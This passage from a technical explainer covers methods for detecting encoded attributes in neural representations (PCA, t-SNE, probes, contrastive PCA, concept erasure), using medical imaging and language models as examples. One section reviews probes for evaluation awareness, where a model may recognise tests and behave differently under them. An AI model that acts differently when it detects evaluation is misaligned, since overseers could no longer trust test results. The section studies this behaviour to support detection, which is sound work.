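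| Biovil-t | 0.65 / 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.67 / 0.78 |
| MedCLIP | 0.59 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.75 / 0.80 |

The neural network decoded sex from every model with an AUC of at least 0.86. Race was harder to decode, but the AUC was still between 0.67 and 0.80.

The gap between images and text may partly explain why the PCA plots showed nothing. The plots contain both image and text vectors, and a large difference between them would account for much of the variance that PCA captures, so one of the two axes would mostly separate images from text. A PCA plot of the images alone would have been more likely to show sex, though it still might not have.

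The nearest-neighbour results for race suggest that t-SNE would not have helped much either. Neighbours predicted race with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62. On CXR-CLIP their AUC was 0.55, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached 0.82. An encoding made up of many small shifts would produce this pattern, and the differences between group averages in these models are small and widely spread.

The disagreements between linear probes and neural networks are harder to interpret. The largest gap is for sex on MedCLIP. There may be no flat boundary that separates men from women in MedCLIP's representations, or the linear probe may have been badly fitted. Sourget and colleagues tuned only its learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, and a probe trained in steps can stop well short of the best weights if the useful directions have little variance.

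The other study of CheXzero, by Yang and colleagues, gives some reason to suspect that Sourget and colleagues' linear probe was poorly fitted. Sourget and colleagues decoded sex from the model with an AUC of 0.75 using a linear probe and 0.93 using a neural network. Yang and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.92, almost the same as the neural network. If both teams used the same vectors, sex is linearly decodable from CheXzero and the score of 0.75 reflects how the probe was trained. The comparison is not exact, since the two teams used different samples and may have used different layers. The scores for race and age are even less comparable, because one team reports scores for particular groups and the other reports an average over groups.

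Biovil's linear probe scored an AUC of 0.45 for race, which is below chance, so reversing its predictions would give 0.55. The probe more likely failed to fit the data and landed below 0.5 through noise than learned a real pattern in reverse, though Sourget and colleagues don't test this. Some racial groups in the data are small, which makes an average over groups noisy. The neural network's 0.70 on the same vectors shows that Biovil encodes race. Refitting the linear probe with a standard logistic regression solver and several penalties would show whether a linear probe can decode it too.

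The best linear scores are stronger evidence. On MedImageInsight, a simple linear classifier decoded all three attributes, although none were visible in the PCA plot.

### Traces of cameras and image files

Patient attributes are hard to isolate because they correlate with many other things. Image processing is easier to study because a researcher can apply it at random. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) took this approach with 47 pretrained image networks in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Some networks had been trained to match images with captions, as CLIP is, some to classify ImageNet photographs, and others on images without labels or captions.

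Ramos and colleagues compressed, sharpened or resized photographs by different amounts, often too slightly for a person to notice, and trained linear probes to identify the setting. With the best caption-trained networks, the probes were over 80% accurate on ImageNet at distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression (chance is 17%), three of sharpening and three of resizing (chance is 33% for each). The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify, but probes on the best networks still scored well above the chance level of 25%.

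The researchers could not assign cameras at random in the same way, so they collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with records of the camera and its settings. People may photograph different subjects with phones than with other cameras, so a probe could infer the camera from the subject. To limit this, the researchers masked the central 90% of every image, which reduced the networks' ability to recognise the subject almost to chance. They also kept each photographer's pictures entirely in either the training data or the test data. Most caption-trained networks could still tell smartphones from other cameras with more than 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

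The t-SNE plots matched these results fairly well. In a plot for one version of CLIP, photographs from the same type of camera were concentrated in certain areas. In a plot for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, photographs from the two types of camera were much more evenly mixed. The original vectors showed the same contrast. With CLIP, 70.1% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, compared with 52.8% for the vision transformer.

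CLIP encodes camera type strongly enough to change which images are close together, so t-SNE can show it. The even mix in the vision transformer's plot is less informative, because neighbours in the earlier 768-dimensional example were about as mixed and a probe could still decode the attribute. Probes predicted camera settings less accurately from most networks of this type than from CLIP, which suggests that their encoding is weaker. ConvNeXt, a more recent design trained on the same kind of labels, was an exception and scored highly on many of these tasks.

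The neighbour counts come from whole photographs, so the subject of the picture may have affected them. To rule this out, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used one photograph of a scene to search for the other. Every network did worse when the remaining photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. One network's success rate fell from almost 100% to less than 85%. Since both photographs show the same scene, the camera must affect the distances between vectors.

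Differences in training may explain why CLIP-type networks keep these traces. Networks that learn from images without labels usually train on heavily altered copies of each image, which teaches them to ignore changes in colour, scale and sharpness. CLIP's training does not use such strong alterations. Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-matching network with and without strong alterations, and found that the alterations reduced the information about processing and cameras in its representation.

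### Gender in word vectors

Researchers had found a related problem several years earlier in *word embeddings*, the vectors that older language systems assign to individual words. Word embeddings reflect the gender stereotypes in the texts they are trained on. Several teams proposed ways to remove this bias and reported large reductions by their own definitions of it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two of these methods and found that they mostly hid the bias.

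After debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words. Suppose a method removes the part of each vector that lies along the line from "he" to "she". The word "nurse" then no longer leans towards either end, but it may still be close to other words that the training texts associate with women, so checking its neighbours can still reveal the stereotype.

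In the chest X-ray models, by contrast, race was hard to predict from an image's nearest neighbours but much easier to predict from a weighted sum of all the numbers in its representation. Which check fails depends on how the representation stores the attribute, so an attribute that one check misses may be easy to detect with another.

### Hidden states of language models

In current language models, researchers usually study the vector computed at each layer for each token, a word or piece of a word. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* examines two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. Its plots and probes agree. At the layers where the linear probes did best, with AUCs of 0.914 and 0.915, the separation was also visible along the leading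 principal components of both models.

A t-SNE plot of the Qwen vectors shows two distinct clusters with a thin margin between them. The researchers take this as confirmation that the separation is real and not an artefact of the classifier. The PCA plots are better evidence for that, because PCA cannot exaggerate a separation. Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.915 corresponds to a δ of 1.94, which is just too small to produce a gap between the groups. So either the vectors are far from normally distributed or t-SNE has pushed the groups apart. The researchers also chose the layers for their high probe scores, so the plots show the model at its most favourable.

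*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is harder to detect. It matters in AI safety because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports linear probes on 35 open models that distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. The best layer was typically a little less than halfway through the network, so a plot of only the last layer would usually miss it. The highest AUC for any model, at its best layer, was 0.86, which corresponds to a δ of about 1.5. A plot of that layer might show one colour shifted relative to the other, but under the normal model there would be no gap between them.

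The choice of token matters too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes on six models, each built from the average difference between 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, one as a test and the other as real use. For five models, a probe on the last token of the prompt worked best in the middle or later layers. For the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the study also averages that model's probe score over all prompt tokens. Any near-chance result from 16 pairs would be weak evidence that the attribute isn't encoded, because so few examples give only a rough estimate of a direction in thousands of dimensions.

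A high probe score can also mislead, because test prompts often differ in format from ordinary requests, for example by offering multiple-choice answers. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from context by using benchmark-style prompts from real use and casually worded tests. At every layer examined, standard linear probes classified more than 94% of the benchmark-style prompts from real use as tests. They missed the casual tests because they had learned the format. Probes trained on paired prompts followed the context instead.

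A plot coloured by the original labels would have the same flaw as those standard probes. If test prompts and ordinary prompts formed two clusters because of their format, the colours would match the clusters, and the plot and the probe would both appear to support the wrong explanation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) partly guards against this. The study built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and selected the best layer for each dataset. It then compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. These baselines can expose a probe that only detects long prompts, but not one that relies on some other feature of the format.

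Some probes also fail on new data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten probes on a model built for studying awareness that the model does not put into words. The probes used the vector just before the model starts its reasoning to predict whether it would produce a particular marker. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and on two of them its confidence interval included chance. Another probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of only 0.485.

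Four of the probes were directions taken from contrasting sets of prompts, and all four scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Poor fitting is a less plausible explanation for these scores than for Biovil's 0.45, because the study applied the directions to a different kind of data from the prompts that produced them. A direction that mostly reflects the format or topic of its original prompts can easily point the wrong way on new ones.

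## Can a better-chosen picture show a weak encoding?

A researcher can choose a plot's axes to show a particular attribute, using the labels, a second dataset or some other hint about where the attribute lies, instead of relying on PCA or t-SNE. The resulting picture can reveal an encoding that accounts for little of the variance, but it can also show groups even when the attribute isn't encoded.

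### Plotting along a probe's direction

The simplest method is to project the points onto a linear probe's weights and draw a histogram of the scores for each group. For sex on MedImageInsight, the histograms should show two overlapping peaks if the normal model holds.

The histogram has to use held-out cases, and partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) illustrates why. PLS-DA is a relative of PCA that chemists and biologists often use for plotting. Its first component is the direction along which the data covary most with the label. For two groups coded 0 and 1, the covariance between a projection $w^\top h$ and the label is $p(1-p)\,w^\top\hat\Delta$, which is largest when $w$ points along the difference between the sample means, $\hat\Delta$. The first component is therefore the difference-of-means probe from earlier.

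Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, generated random points, labelled them at random and plotted them with PLS-DA. As they increased the number of dimensions relative to cases, the two labelled groups moved further apart in the plot, but cross-validated error stayed close to 50%.

The size of the false separation is easy to calculate. With random labels the true difference is zero, so $\hat\Delta$ consists entirely of estimation error, with a length of about $2\sqrt{d/n}$ when every number has a variance of 1. The cases that produced the error are separated by that many standard deviations along it. For the four ratios that Ruiz-Perez and colleagues used, this gives:

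| Cases : dimensions | Separation in the training plot | Training cases on the correct side | Cross-validated error in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 1.4 | 76% | 53% |
| 1 : 2 | 2.8 | 92% | 53% |
| 1 : 20 | 8.9 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 : 200 | 28 | over 99.9% | 48% |

A gap appears only when the separation is above 2, so random labels can produce one once there are more dimensions than cases. With Fisher's linear discriminant, they can produce one once there are fewer than about two cases per dimension. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues note that datasets with 50 samples and 50,000 genes are common.

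A plot of a probe's training cases overstates the separation between classes even when the encoding is real. In the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions and a δ of 1.2, a difference-of-means probe trained on 300 cases separates the two classes by 3.9 standard deviations on those cases, but by only 0.37 on new ones.

A histogram of the probe's held-out scores shows the shape of the difference between groups, though it can't show a stronger encoding than the probe's AUC implies. A moderate AUC could come from a small shift in every patient or a large shift in a few, and the histogram helps distinguish the two. Plotting the held-out scores against a suspected confounder such as age shows whether the groups still differ among patients of similar ages.

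### Guided PCA

Reese, Archer and colleagues (2013) introduced guided PCA in *A new statistic for identifying batch effects in high-throughput genomic data*. It detects the same kind of technical differences between batches that kBET detects, and provides a statistic and a significance test as well as a plot.

Let $X$ be the centred data with one row per case, and let $Y$ have one column per batch, with a 1 for each case in that batch and a 0 for the rest. Ordinary PCA decomposes $X$, whereas guided PCA decomposes $Y^\top X$, in which each row is the sum of one batch's vectors. With two batches, the first guided direction is again the difference between the sample means. The test statistic compares the variance along it with the variance along the first ordinary component:

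$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X v_{\text{guided}})}{\mathrm{Var}(X v_{\text{PCA}})}.$$

A value near 1 means that the batches differ along a direction with almost as much variance as any in the data. (This ratio was originally written as δ, but it is unrelated to the separation δ used here.) A permutation test then recalculates the ratio for 1,000 random shuffles of the batch labels. *The gPCA Package for Identifying Batch Effects in High-Throughput Genomic Data* (Reese, 2013) gives a worked example with 500 samples and 1,000 features, in which the ratio was 0.57 and no shuffle produced a higher one.

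The ratio means little unless it is compared with ratios from shuffled labels. With 3,000 cases, 1,024 uncorrelated dimensions and no encoding, it would still be about 0.53. A δ of 1.2 would raise it to about 0.68, far outside the range of the shuffled values, even though the first principal component contains no information about the attribute. The permutation test is valid because guided PCA overfits each set of shuffled labels too. The guided plot doesn't include this comparison, so it can show false groups, just as a PLS-DA plot can.

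Guided PCA can still miss an encoding in a low-variance direction. In the earlier example with three numbers, the first varies most and only the third separates the groups. With 3,000 cases and shuffled labels, the guided direction follows chance differences in the first number, and the ratio is usually close to 1. With the real labels, the direction shifts towards the third number, which has little variance, and the ratio typically falls to about 0.3. Only an unusually high ratio counts as a detection, so the test misses the encoding. Dividing each number by its within-group standard deviation beforehand would fix this example, but as with ordinary PCA, rescaling doesn't always help.

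*A Novel Statistical Method to Diagnose, Quantify and Correct Batch Effects* raises another limitation of guided PCA, which gives one overall result for all the components. The paper's own method tests each component separately, so an analyst can see which ones contain the batch effect.

### Contrastive PCA

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, remove large sources of unwanted variation with a second, *background* dataset that has the same variation but lacks the pattern of interest. If $C_X$ is the covariance of the main dataset and $C_Y$ that of the background, contrastive PCA finds the direction $v$ of length 1 that maximises

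$$v^\top (C_X - \alpha C_Y)\,v.$$

The contrast strength α sets the penalty for variance in the background. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA, and as α grows it keeps only directions in which the background barely varies.

Contrastive PCA works well on the example with three numbers, whose total variances are 100, 1 and 0.10. If the background contains only one of the two groups, its variances are 100, 1 and 0.01. With α = 2, the contrasts are −100, −1 and 0.08, so the number that separates the groups becomes the first component.

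Abid and colleagues tested contrastive PCA on 5,000 images of a handwritten 0 or 1 over a photograph of grass. The grass accounted for most of the variance, and the digits were hard to tell apart in a PCA plot. With separate photographs of grass as the background dataset, contrastive PCA showed two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of sky worked about as well, so the background dataset doesn't have to match exactly. They also tested protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, including some mice with a form of Down syndrome. PCA mixed the mice with and without the syndrome, but contrastive PCA mostly separated them when the background dataset came from mice that had not received shocks.

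The method needs no labels for the points it plots, but someone has to choose a suitable background. To look for an encoding of sex in an X-ray model, X-rays of men alone would be a natural choice. A background with the same mix of men and women as the plotted data would also remove the difference between them.

Even a good background dataset can't reveal an encoding that is too weak for the number of cases. In the 1,024-dimensional example with 3,000 cases, δ is 1.2, and no method without labels can sort the points when δ is below 1.53. Background data could only help estimate the noise covariance, and that limit already applies when the noise is known to be isotropic.

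The choice of α also gives the analyst several chances to find a pattern. The standard procedure tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000 and displays a few dissimilar plots. Abid and colleagues warn that the method gives no p-values and that analysts need to check any pattern by other means.

### Guided tours

A *tour* is an animation that rotates smoothly through many two-dimensional views of the data. A random tour would eventually come close to every view, but in high dimensions that takes far too long. With 1,024 dimensions and isotropic noise, the probability that a random view shows at least half of the separation between two groups is about $10^{-64}$.

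Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, chose the views in advance. They studied networks that sort images into ten classes. For each class, they took the first principal component of that class's points alone, then built tours that move between views defined by pairs of these directions. The planned tours were easier to interpret than random tours through the space spanned by the same ten directions.

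The class-specific directions also revealed groups within a class. One network classified clothing, and its training labels did not distinguish types of sandal. In the middle layers, a histogram of the sandals along the sandal direction had two peaks, with flat sandals at one end and high heels at the other. The t-SNE plots did not show two clear groups of sandals. For bags, t-SNE showed two clusters in the early layers, one of bags with a raised handle and one of the rest, but these merged in the last layers. The histogram still had two peaks in those layers, though they nearly touched.

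These directions follow the largest variation within a class and ignore differences between class means. They can show an attribute that dominates one class but is hidden in the full dataset. An attribute that accounts for little of the variance within every class will not appear, as in an ordinary PCA plot. To look for a specific attribute, a researcher could use a probe's direction as one axis of the tour and plot only held-out cases.

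### SOMtime

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) claim in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* that a picture made without labels can show attributes that PCA, UMAP and t-SNE largely miss. Their preprint uses a *self-organising map*, a square grid of prototype vectors. Each training step takes a data point, finds the nearest prototype, and moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid towards the point. As a result, neighbouring prototypes come to represent similar data.

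SOMtime gives each point three coordinates. Two are the grid position of its nearest prototype, and the third is its distance from that prototype. Bingham and colleagues report that the third coordinate follows age and income, which they had withheld from the map. They tested it on 22 questions about ethics from the World Values Survey in five countries, and on 25 columns of US census data. The baselines were PCA, UMAP, t-SNE, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) and Isomap, another method for drawing high-dimensional data. Each baseline could use either its best single axis or the best linear combination of all its axes. The rank correlations were:

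| Data | Withheld attribute | SOMtime's third axis | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Canada | age | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Survey, Germany | age | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Survey, Romania | age | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Survey, China | age | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Survey, USA | age | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Census | age | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Census | income | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Census | capital gains | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The preprint describes SOMtime's correlation with capital gains as 5.4 times that of the strongest baseline, but this comparison includes only linear combinations. A single autoencoder axis reached a rank correlation of 0.40, and its ordinary correlation was slightly higher than SOMtime's.

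Bingham and colleagues distinguish *structured leakage*, where an attribute correlates with a single direction in the representation, from *probe-recoverable leakage*, where some classifier can predict the attribute. They argue that structured leakage matters more for uses such as clustering, which can pick up the attribute without a trained probe. But their definition counts any direction, including one that only a linear probe could find. In the 1,024-dimensional example with a δ of 1.2, the best direction has a correlation of 0.51 with the attribute, yet no plot made without labels would show it. Their definition is therefore better at separating linear from nonlinear decoding than visible from hidden attributes.

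The preprint does not compare SOMtime with a probe on the full input. Its PCA baseline is close to a linear probe, since 22 components of 22 survey questions contain all the linear information in the answers, so a linear probe for age in Canada would probably reach a correlation of about 0.44. Once the map is trained, however, a person's distance from the nearest prototype depends only on their answers. If that distance really has a correlation of 0.85 with age, a sufficiently flexible probe on the same answers should be able to match it. Testing such a probe on held-out people would show whether the survey contains that much information about age.

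Without this test, the result is hard to interpret. The map for Canada has about 194,000 prototypes for 4,018 people, or 48 per person, so the distance mostly measures how closely the map fits each individual. People with unusual answers may fit less well, and how unusual someone's answers are may depend on age. The fit could also depend on the order of the people in training, which would be a problem if that order was related to age. The correlation also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which alone moved it between 0.62 and 0.85 for Canada, though even the lowest value is above every baseline.

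SOMtime probably would not help with the encodings discussed here. Bingham and colleagues tested it only on tables with a few dozen columns and on attributes with a natural order, and they say that race and gender would need different measures. Also, if two equally common, normally distributed groups differ only by a shift, they are mirror images of each other, so points from both are on average equally far from their nearest prototypes. The third axis would then contain no systematic information about the attribute, however large the shift.

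### The lineup protocol

For every picture in this section, a viewer has to decide whether a pattern is real. Buja, Wickham and colleagues developed the *lineup protocol* to turn that judgement into a test. The researcher makes 19 copies of the plot, each with its labels shuffled, and hides the real plot at a random position among them. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the representation doesn't encode the attribute, the real plot's colouring is as random as the others, so a single viewer has a 5% chance of picking it.

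More viewers make the test stricter. If five people each see a separate set of shuffled plots, there is a 2.3% chance that at least two pick the real one by guessing, and a 0.1% chance that at least three do. Showing everyone the same set weakens the evidence, because one shuffled plot that happens to look striking can mislead them all.

A lineup is a permutation test in which a person judges the plots by eye instead of using a formula, so nobody has to specify the pattern in advance. In the earlier puzzle about a text classifier, sentences that mentioned a country lay closer to the centre of the PCA plot, and a linear probe missed the feature. A viewer could well pick that plot out of a lineup, for a reason the researcher had not thought to test. The shuffled plots also help viewers avoid reading patterns into noise, because they show how much clumping chance produces.

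With a supervised projection, the researcher has to refit the axes for every shuffle of the labels. If the axes come from the real labels and only the colours change, overfitting will separate the groups in the real plot but not in the other 19, so viewers will pick out the real one even when there is no encoding. With refitting, PLS-DA on high-dimensional noise would produce 20 plots with equally clear groups, and viewers could only guess. The same rule applies to contrastive PCA if the researcher uses the labels to choose the background or the contrast strength.

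A lineup can't recover anything that the projection has removed. In the example with three numbers, the first two principal components are independent of the attribute, so the real plot and the shuffled ones differ only by chance, and adding more viewers would not improve detection.

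## Does the model use an attribute that can be decoded?

A researcher trains a probe to predict the attribute, but the network's output layer was trained for another task, so their weights can point in unrelated directions. A high probe score therefore doesn't show whether the attribute affects the network's answers.

### Shared features and shared outputs

Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem using points that each have two features and vary in colour (blue or orange) and shape (cross or circle). In the simplest case, the first feature determines colour and the second determines shape, so predicting colour and predicting shape are unrelated tasks. A network trained on colour needs only the first feature, so a probe on that feature can't predict shape.

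Tasks can also share features but not outputs. For example, colour may depend on the sum of two features and shape on their difference. A probe on the colour network's features can then predict shape perfectly, even though shape has no bearing on the network's answer. If the tasks share outputs too, for example because almost all blue points are crosses, a classifier for colour also classifies shape.

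A successful probe rules out unrelated tasks, but it can't distinguish shared features from shared outputs. Suppose the last layer computes a disease score $s = w^\top h + b$, and Δ is the difference between the mean vectors of men and women. The average scores of the two groups then differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid a=0] = w^\top\Delta.$$

A linear probe can succeed whenever Δ is not zero, but both sexes have the same average disease score if $w$ is perpendicular to Δ. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, a probe that subtracts one from the other has an AUC of 0.94, but if the disease score is their sum, its average is the same for both sexes.

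Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. Real probes are less sensitive, but even a perfect probe score would not show that the model's output depends on the attribute.

### Is a missing pattern evidence of non-use?

Glocker and colleagues suggest plotting both the representation and the disease scores to check whether the attribute varies along the same direction as disease. If neither plot shows a pattern, they write, one may be "carefully optimistic" that the tasks share only features. Their disease detector's representation showed no obvious pattern for sex or race, and neither did its scores, apart from a slight shift for pleural effusion in Black patients.

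However, the scores still differed between racial groups after the researchers matched the groups for age and disease, and four of the six comparisons were statistically significant. Asian patients' scores differed from those of the other two groups for "no finding", the label for a scan without disease, and Black patients' scores differed from those of the other two for pleural effusion. On the matched test set, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.

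The output therefore depends on race or on something that varies with it. One possibility is error in the labels. If doctors misdiagnose one group more often, groups with matching labels can still differ in how much disease they have.

Neither score differed significantly between the sexes (corrected p-values of 0.18 and 0.24). But with 3,000 patients, these tests could easily have missed a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, a shift of that size could give one sex a false-positive rate of 20% and the other about 25%. Before matching, Glocker and colleagues had found shifts in false-positive rates of only 3 to 5 percentage points between racial groups.

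In the network trained jointly on disease, sex and race, sex and disease were clearest on different principal components, and the researchers saw no obvious pattern by sex in the disease scores. Tests nonetheless found that both disease scores differed by sex (p = 0.00085 and 0.034). An output layer can weight several principal components at once, so finding sex and disease on different components does not rule out that the model uses sex to predict disease.

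Glocker and colleagues themselves warn that visual inspection may miss weak correlations between tasks. Comparing the average scores of matched groups, with a confidence interval, is more informative than looking for a pattern. The difference in averages estimates $w^\top\Delta$ directly, and the interval shows how large an effect the data can rule out.

### A small direction with a large weight

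An attribute's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its effect on the output, because the next layer can make up for a small signal with a large weight. If a network divides one of its numbers by $c$ and multiplies the matching weight by $c$, the output stays the same:

$$(c\,w_j)\left(\frac{h_j}{c}\right) = w_j h_j.$$

However, the variance of that number falls by a factor of $c^2$. In the earlier example with three numbers, the third separates the groups but accounts for only 0.1% of their total variance. If the output is 0.1 times the first number plus 10 times the third, the third contributes about 91% of the output's variance, and the groups' average outputs are 4.2 within-group standard deviations apart.

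Training methods that penalise large weights make extreme cases less likely but don't remove the problem. In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, for instance, the hard feature accounted for about 5% of the variance but fully determined one of the outputs.

### Removing the attribute

A more direct way to test whether a network uses an attribute is to change the representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher removes the attribute from one layer, runs the rest of the network and measures how much worse the network performs its task.

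Their method of removal was iterative null-space projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe with weights $v$ and deletes the part of each vector that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

After the researcher removes the directions that a linear probe uses, a new probe may still find the attribute in the remaining directions. The researcher therefore keeps training probes and removing their directions until linear probes can no longer find the attribute. As a control, amnesic probing separately removes the same number of random directions.

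*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) argues that the number of rounds should not be read as the number of dimensions the attribute occupies, because the count can change when the same vectors are expressed in different coordinates. For an attribute with two values, removing a single direction, the difference between the group means, is enough to prevent linear classifiers from decoding the attribute.

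*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method of the same name (least-squares concept erasure), proves that the group means are equal if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as log loss. This second condition is called *linear guardedness*. Equal means imply it because a linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's mean vector, and the average of a convex loss over the group can't be lower than the loss at that average score. If the groups have the same mean vector, giving everyone that vector's score therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

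LEACE equalises the means while changing the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. With two groups, its formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^2}\,\Delta,$$

where μ is the overall mean. The fraction is the score of the best linear probe, scaled so that the group averages are 1 apart. LEACE subtracts that multiple of Δ from each vector, which moves both groups' means to μ.

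At a linear output layer, LEACE subtracts the same fraction times $w^\top\Delta$ from the output. It therefore changes the output only if the groups' average outputs differ, which a researcher can check without erasing anything. LEACE is more useful at earlier layers, where nonlinear computation follows and this shortcut doesn't work.

*LEACE* repeats amnesic probing on BERT for parts of speech. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Erasure with LEACE changed BERT's word predictions little in the first eight layers and harmed them most at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Linear probes for part of speech do best before layer 11, so the layer where an attribute is easiest to decode need not be the one where it matters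 most.

The paper also erases part-of-speech information from the input to each layer in turn. For LLaMA-30B, this raised the average prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.16, so the choice of method strongly affects how important an attribute appears to be.

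Even LEACE may overstate that importance. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits after the erasure, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. Losing information about parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than that. The erasure probably also produced internal states that later layers can't process properly. Removing random directions doesn't control for this unless it disturbs the network as much as the erasure does.

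### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE leaves the four clusters at the corners of a square unchanged, because both colours already have the same mean. Later layers of a network are nonlinear and could still extract the colour, so the network may still be using the attribute even if its behaviour stays the same after linear erasure. *LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

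A softmax classifier, which picks the class with the highest score, can be enough to recover the attribute. Besides their proof for the four clusters, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of short biographies after erasing gender. They trained a classifier to sort the biographies into arbitrary classes chosen to reveal gender, and with four to eight classes it recovered gender almost completely. This shows that leakage is possible, but in their tests with pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to predict the profession revealed much less about gender.

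The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. In the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions and a δ of 1.2, the group means estimated from 3,000 cases are too noisy to locate Δ accurately. Removing the estimated direction would look perfect on those 3,000 cases, but it leaves a true separation of about 0.84, so the best linear classifier would still have an AUC of 0.72 on new cases, compared with 0.80 before erasure.

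### When removal damages the wrong features

Removal can also suggest that a network uses an attribute when it doesn't. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) attribute this error to the probe. They consider a representation in which some features depend on the attribute and others serve only the main task. A probe can put weight on the task features even if the attribute's features separate the attribute labels perfectly.

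The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest points. If the task features also separate the attribute's labels for those nearest points, giving these features a little weight widens the margin. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses them, even though accuracy was already 100% without them.

Deleting the probe's direction from the representation then mixes the two kinds of feature or removes task features outright, and later rounds of INLP can't undo the damage. This can happen even when the task feature doesn't differ between groups. Suppose the first number in a representation is a signal for sex plus noise, and the second is almost exactly the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. Projecting out that direction replaces both numbers with roughly their average. A disease score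 that uses only the second number was independent of sex before the projection, but depends on it afterward. LEACE would leave the second number unchanged here, because that number's mean doesn't differ between the sexes.

Kumar and colleagues tested this problem by training classifiers on data in which the attribute never varied, so that they had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever the attribute and the task were correlated, and stayed higher only when they were not. On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60% whenever attribute and task were correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that all three classifiers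 relied on the attribute.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where the researchers could edit the attribute in the text, the classifier depended on the attribute more after a few rounds of INLP than it had at the start. Adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second classifier can predict the attribute, did not fully remove the attribute and sometimes made a classifier that hadn't used it start doing so.

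These results are evidence against INLP more than against removal in general. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two alternatives that use group means instead of repeated probes. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that LEACE has a related problem when the attribute is correlated with the task.

One of their datasets contains 19,237 chest X-rays, in which 88% of the images with a chest drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Imagine a detector whose representation contains no information about drains beyond what the diagnosis implies. The mean vectors of images with and without drains still differ, because the two groups have different diagnoses. Their difference is

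$$\Delta = (0.88 - 0.11)\,(\mu_{\text{collapsed}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}),$$

so it points exactly along the direction that separates the diagnoses. LEACE would remove that direction, and a linear detector would lose everything it uses to tell the diagnoses apart. A researcher could then conclude that it had depended entirely on drains.

If a linear score still separates the diagnoses after erasure, it must offset the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs by scoring images with drains lower than others with the same diagnosis. If collapsed lungs average $d$ points higher than normal ones, with or without a drain, the reduction for drains must average $0.77d$ for images with and without drains to have equal average scores overall. Under the normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 among images that match on drains would have an AUC of only 0.63 at telling a collapsed lung with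 a drain from a normal lung without one.

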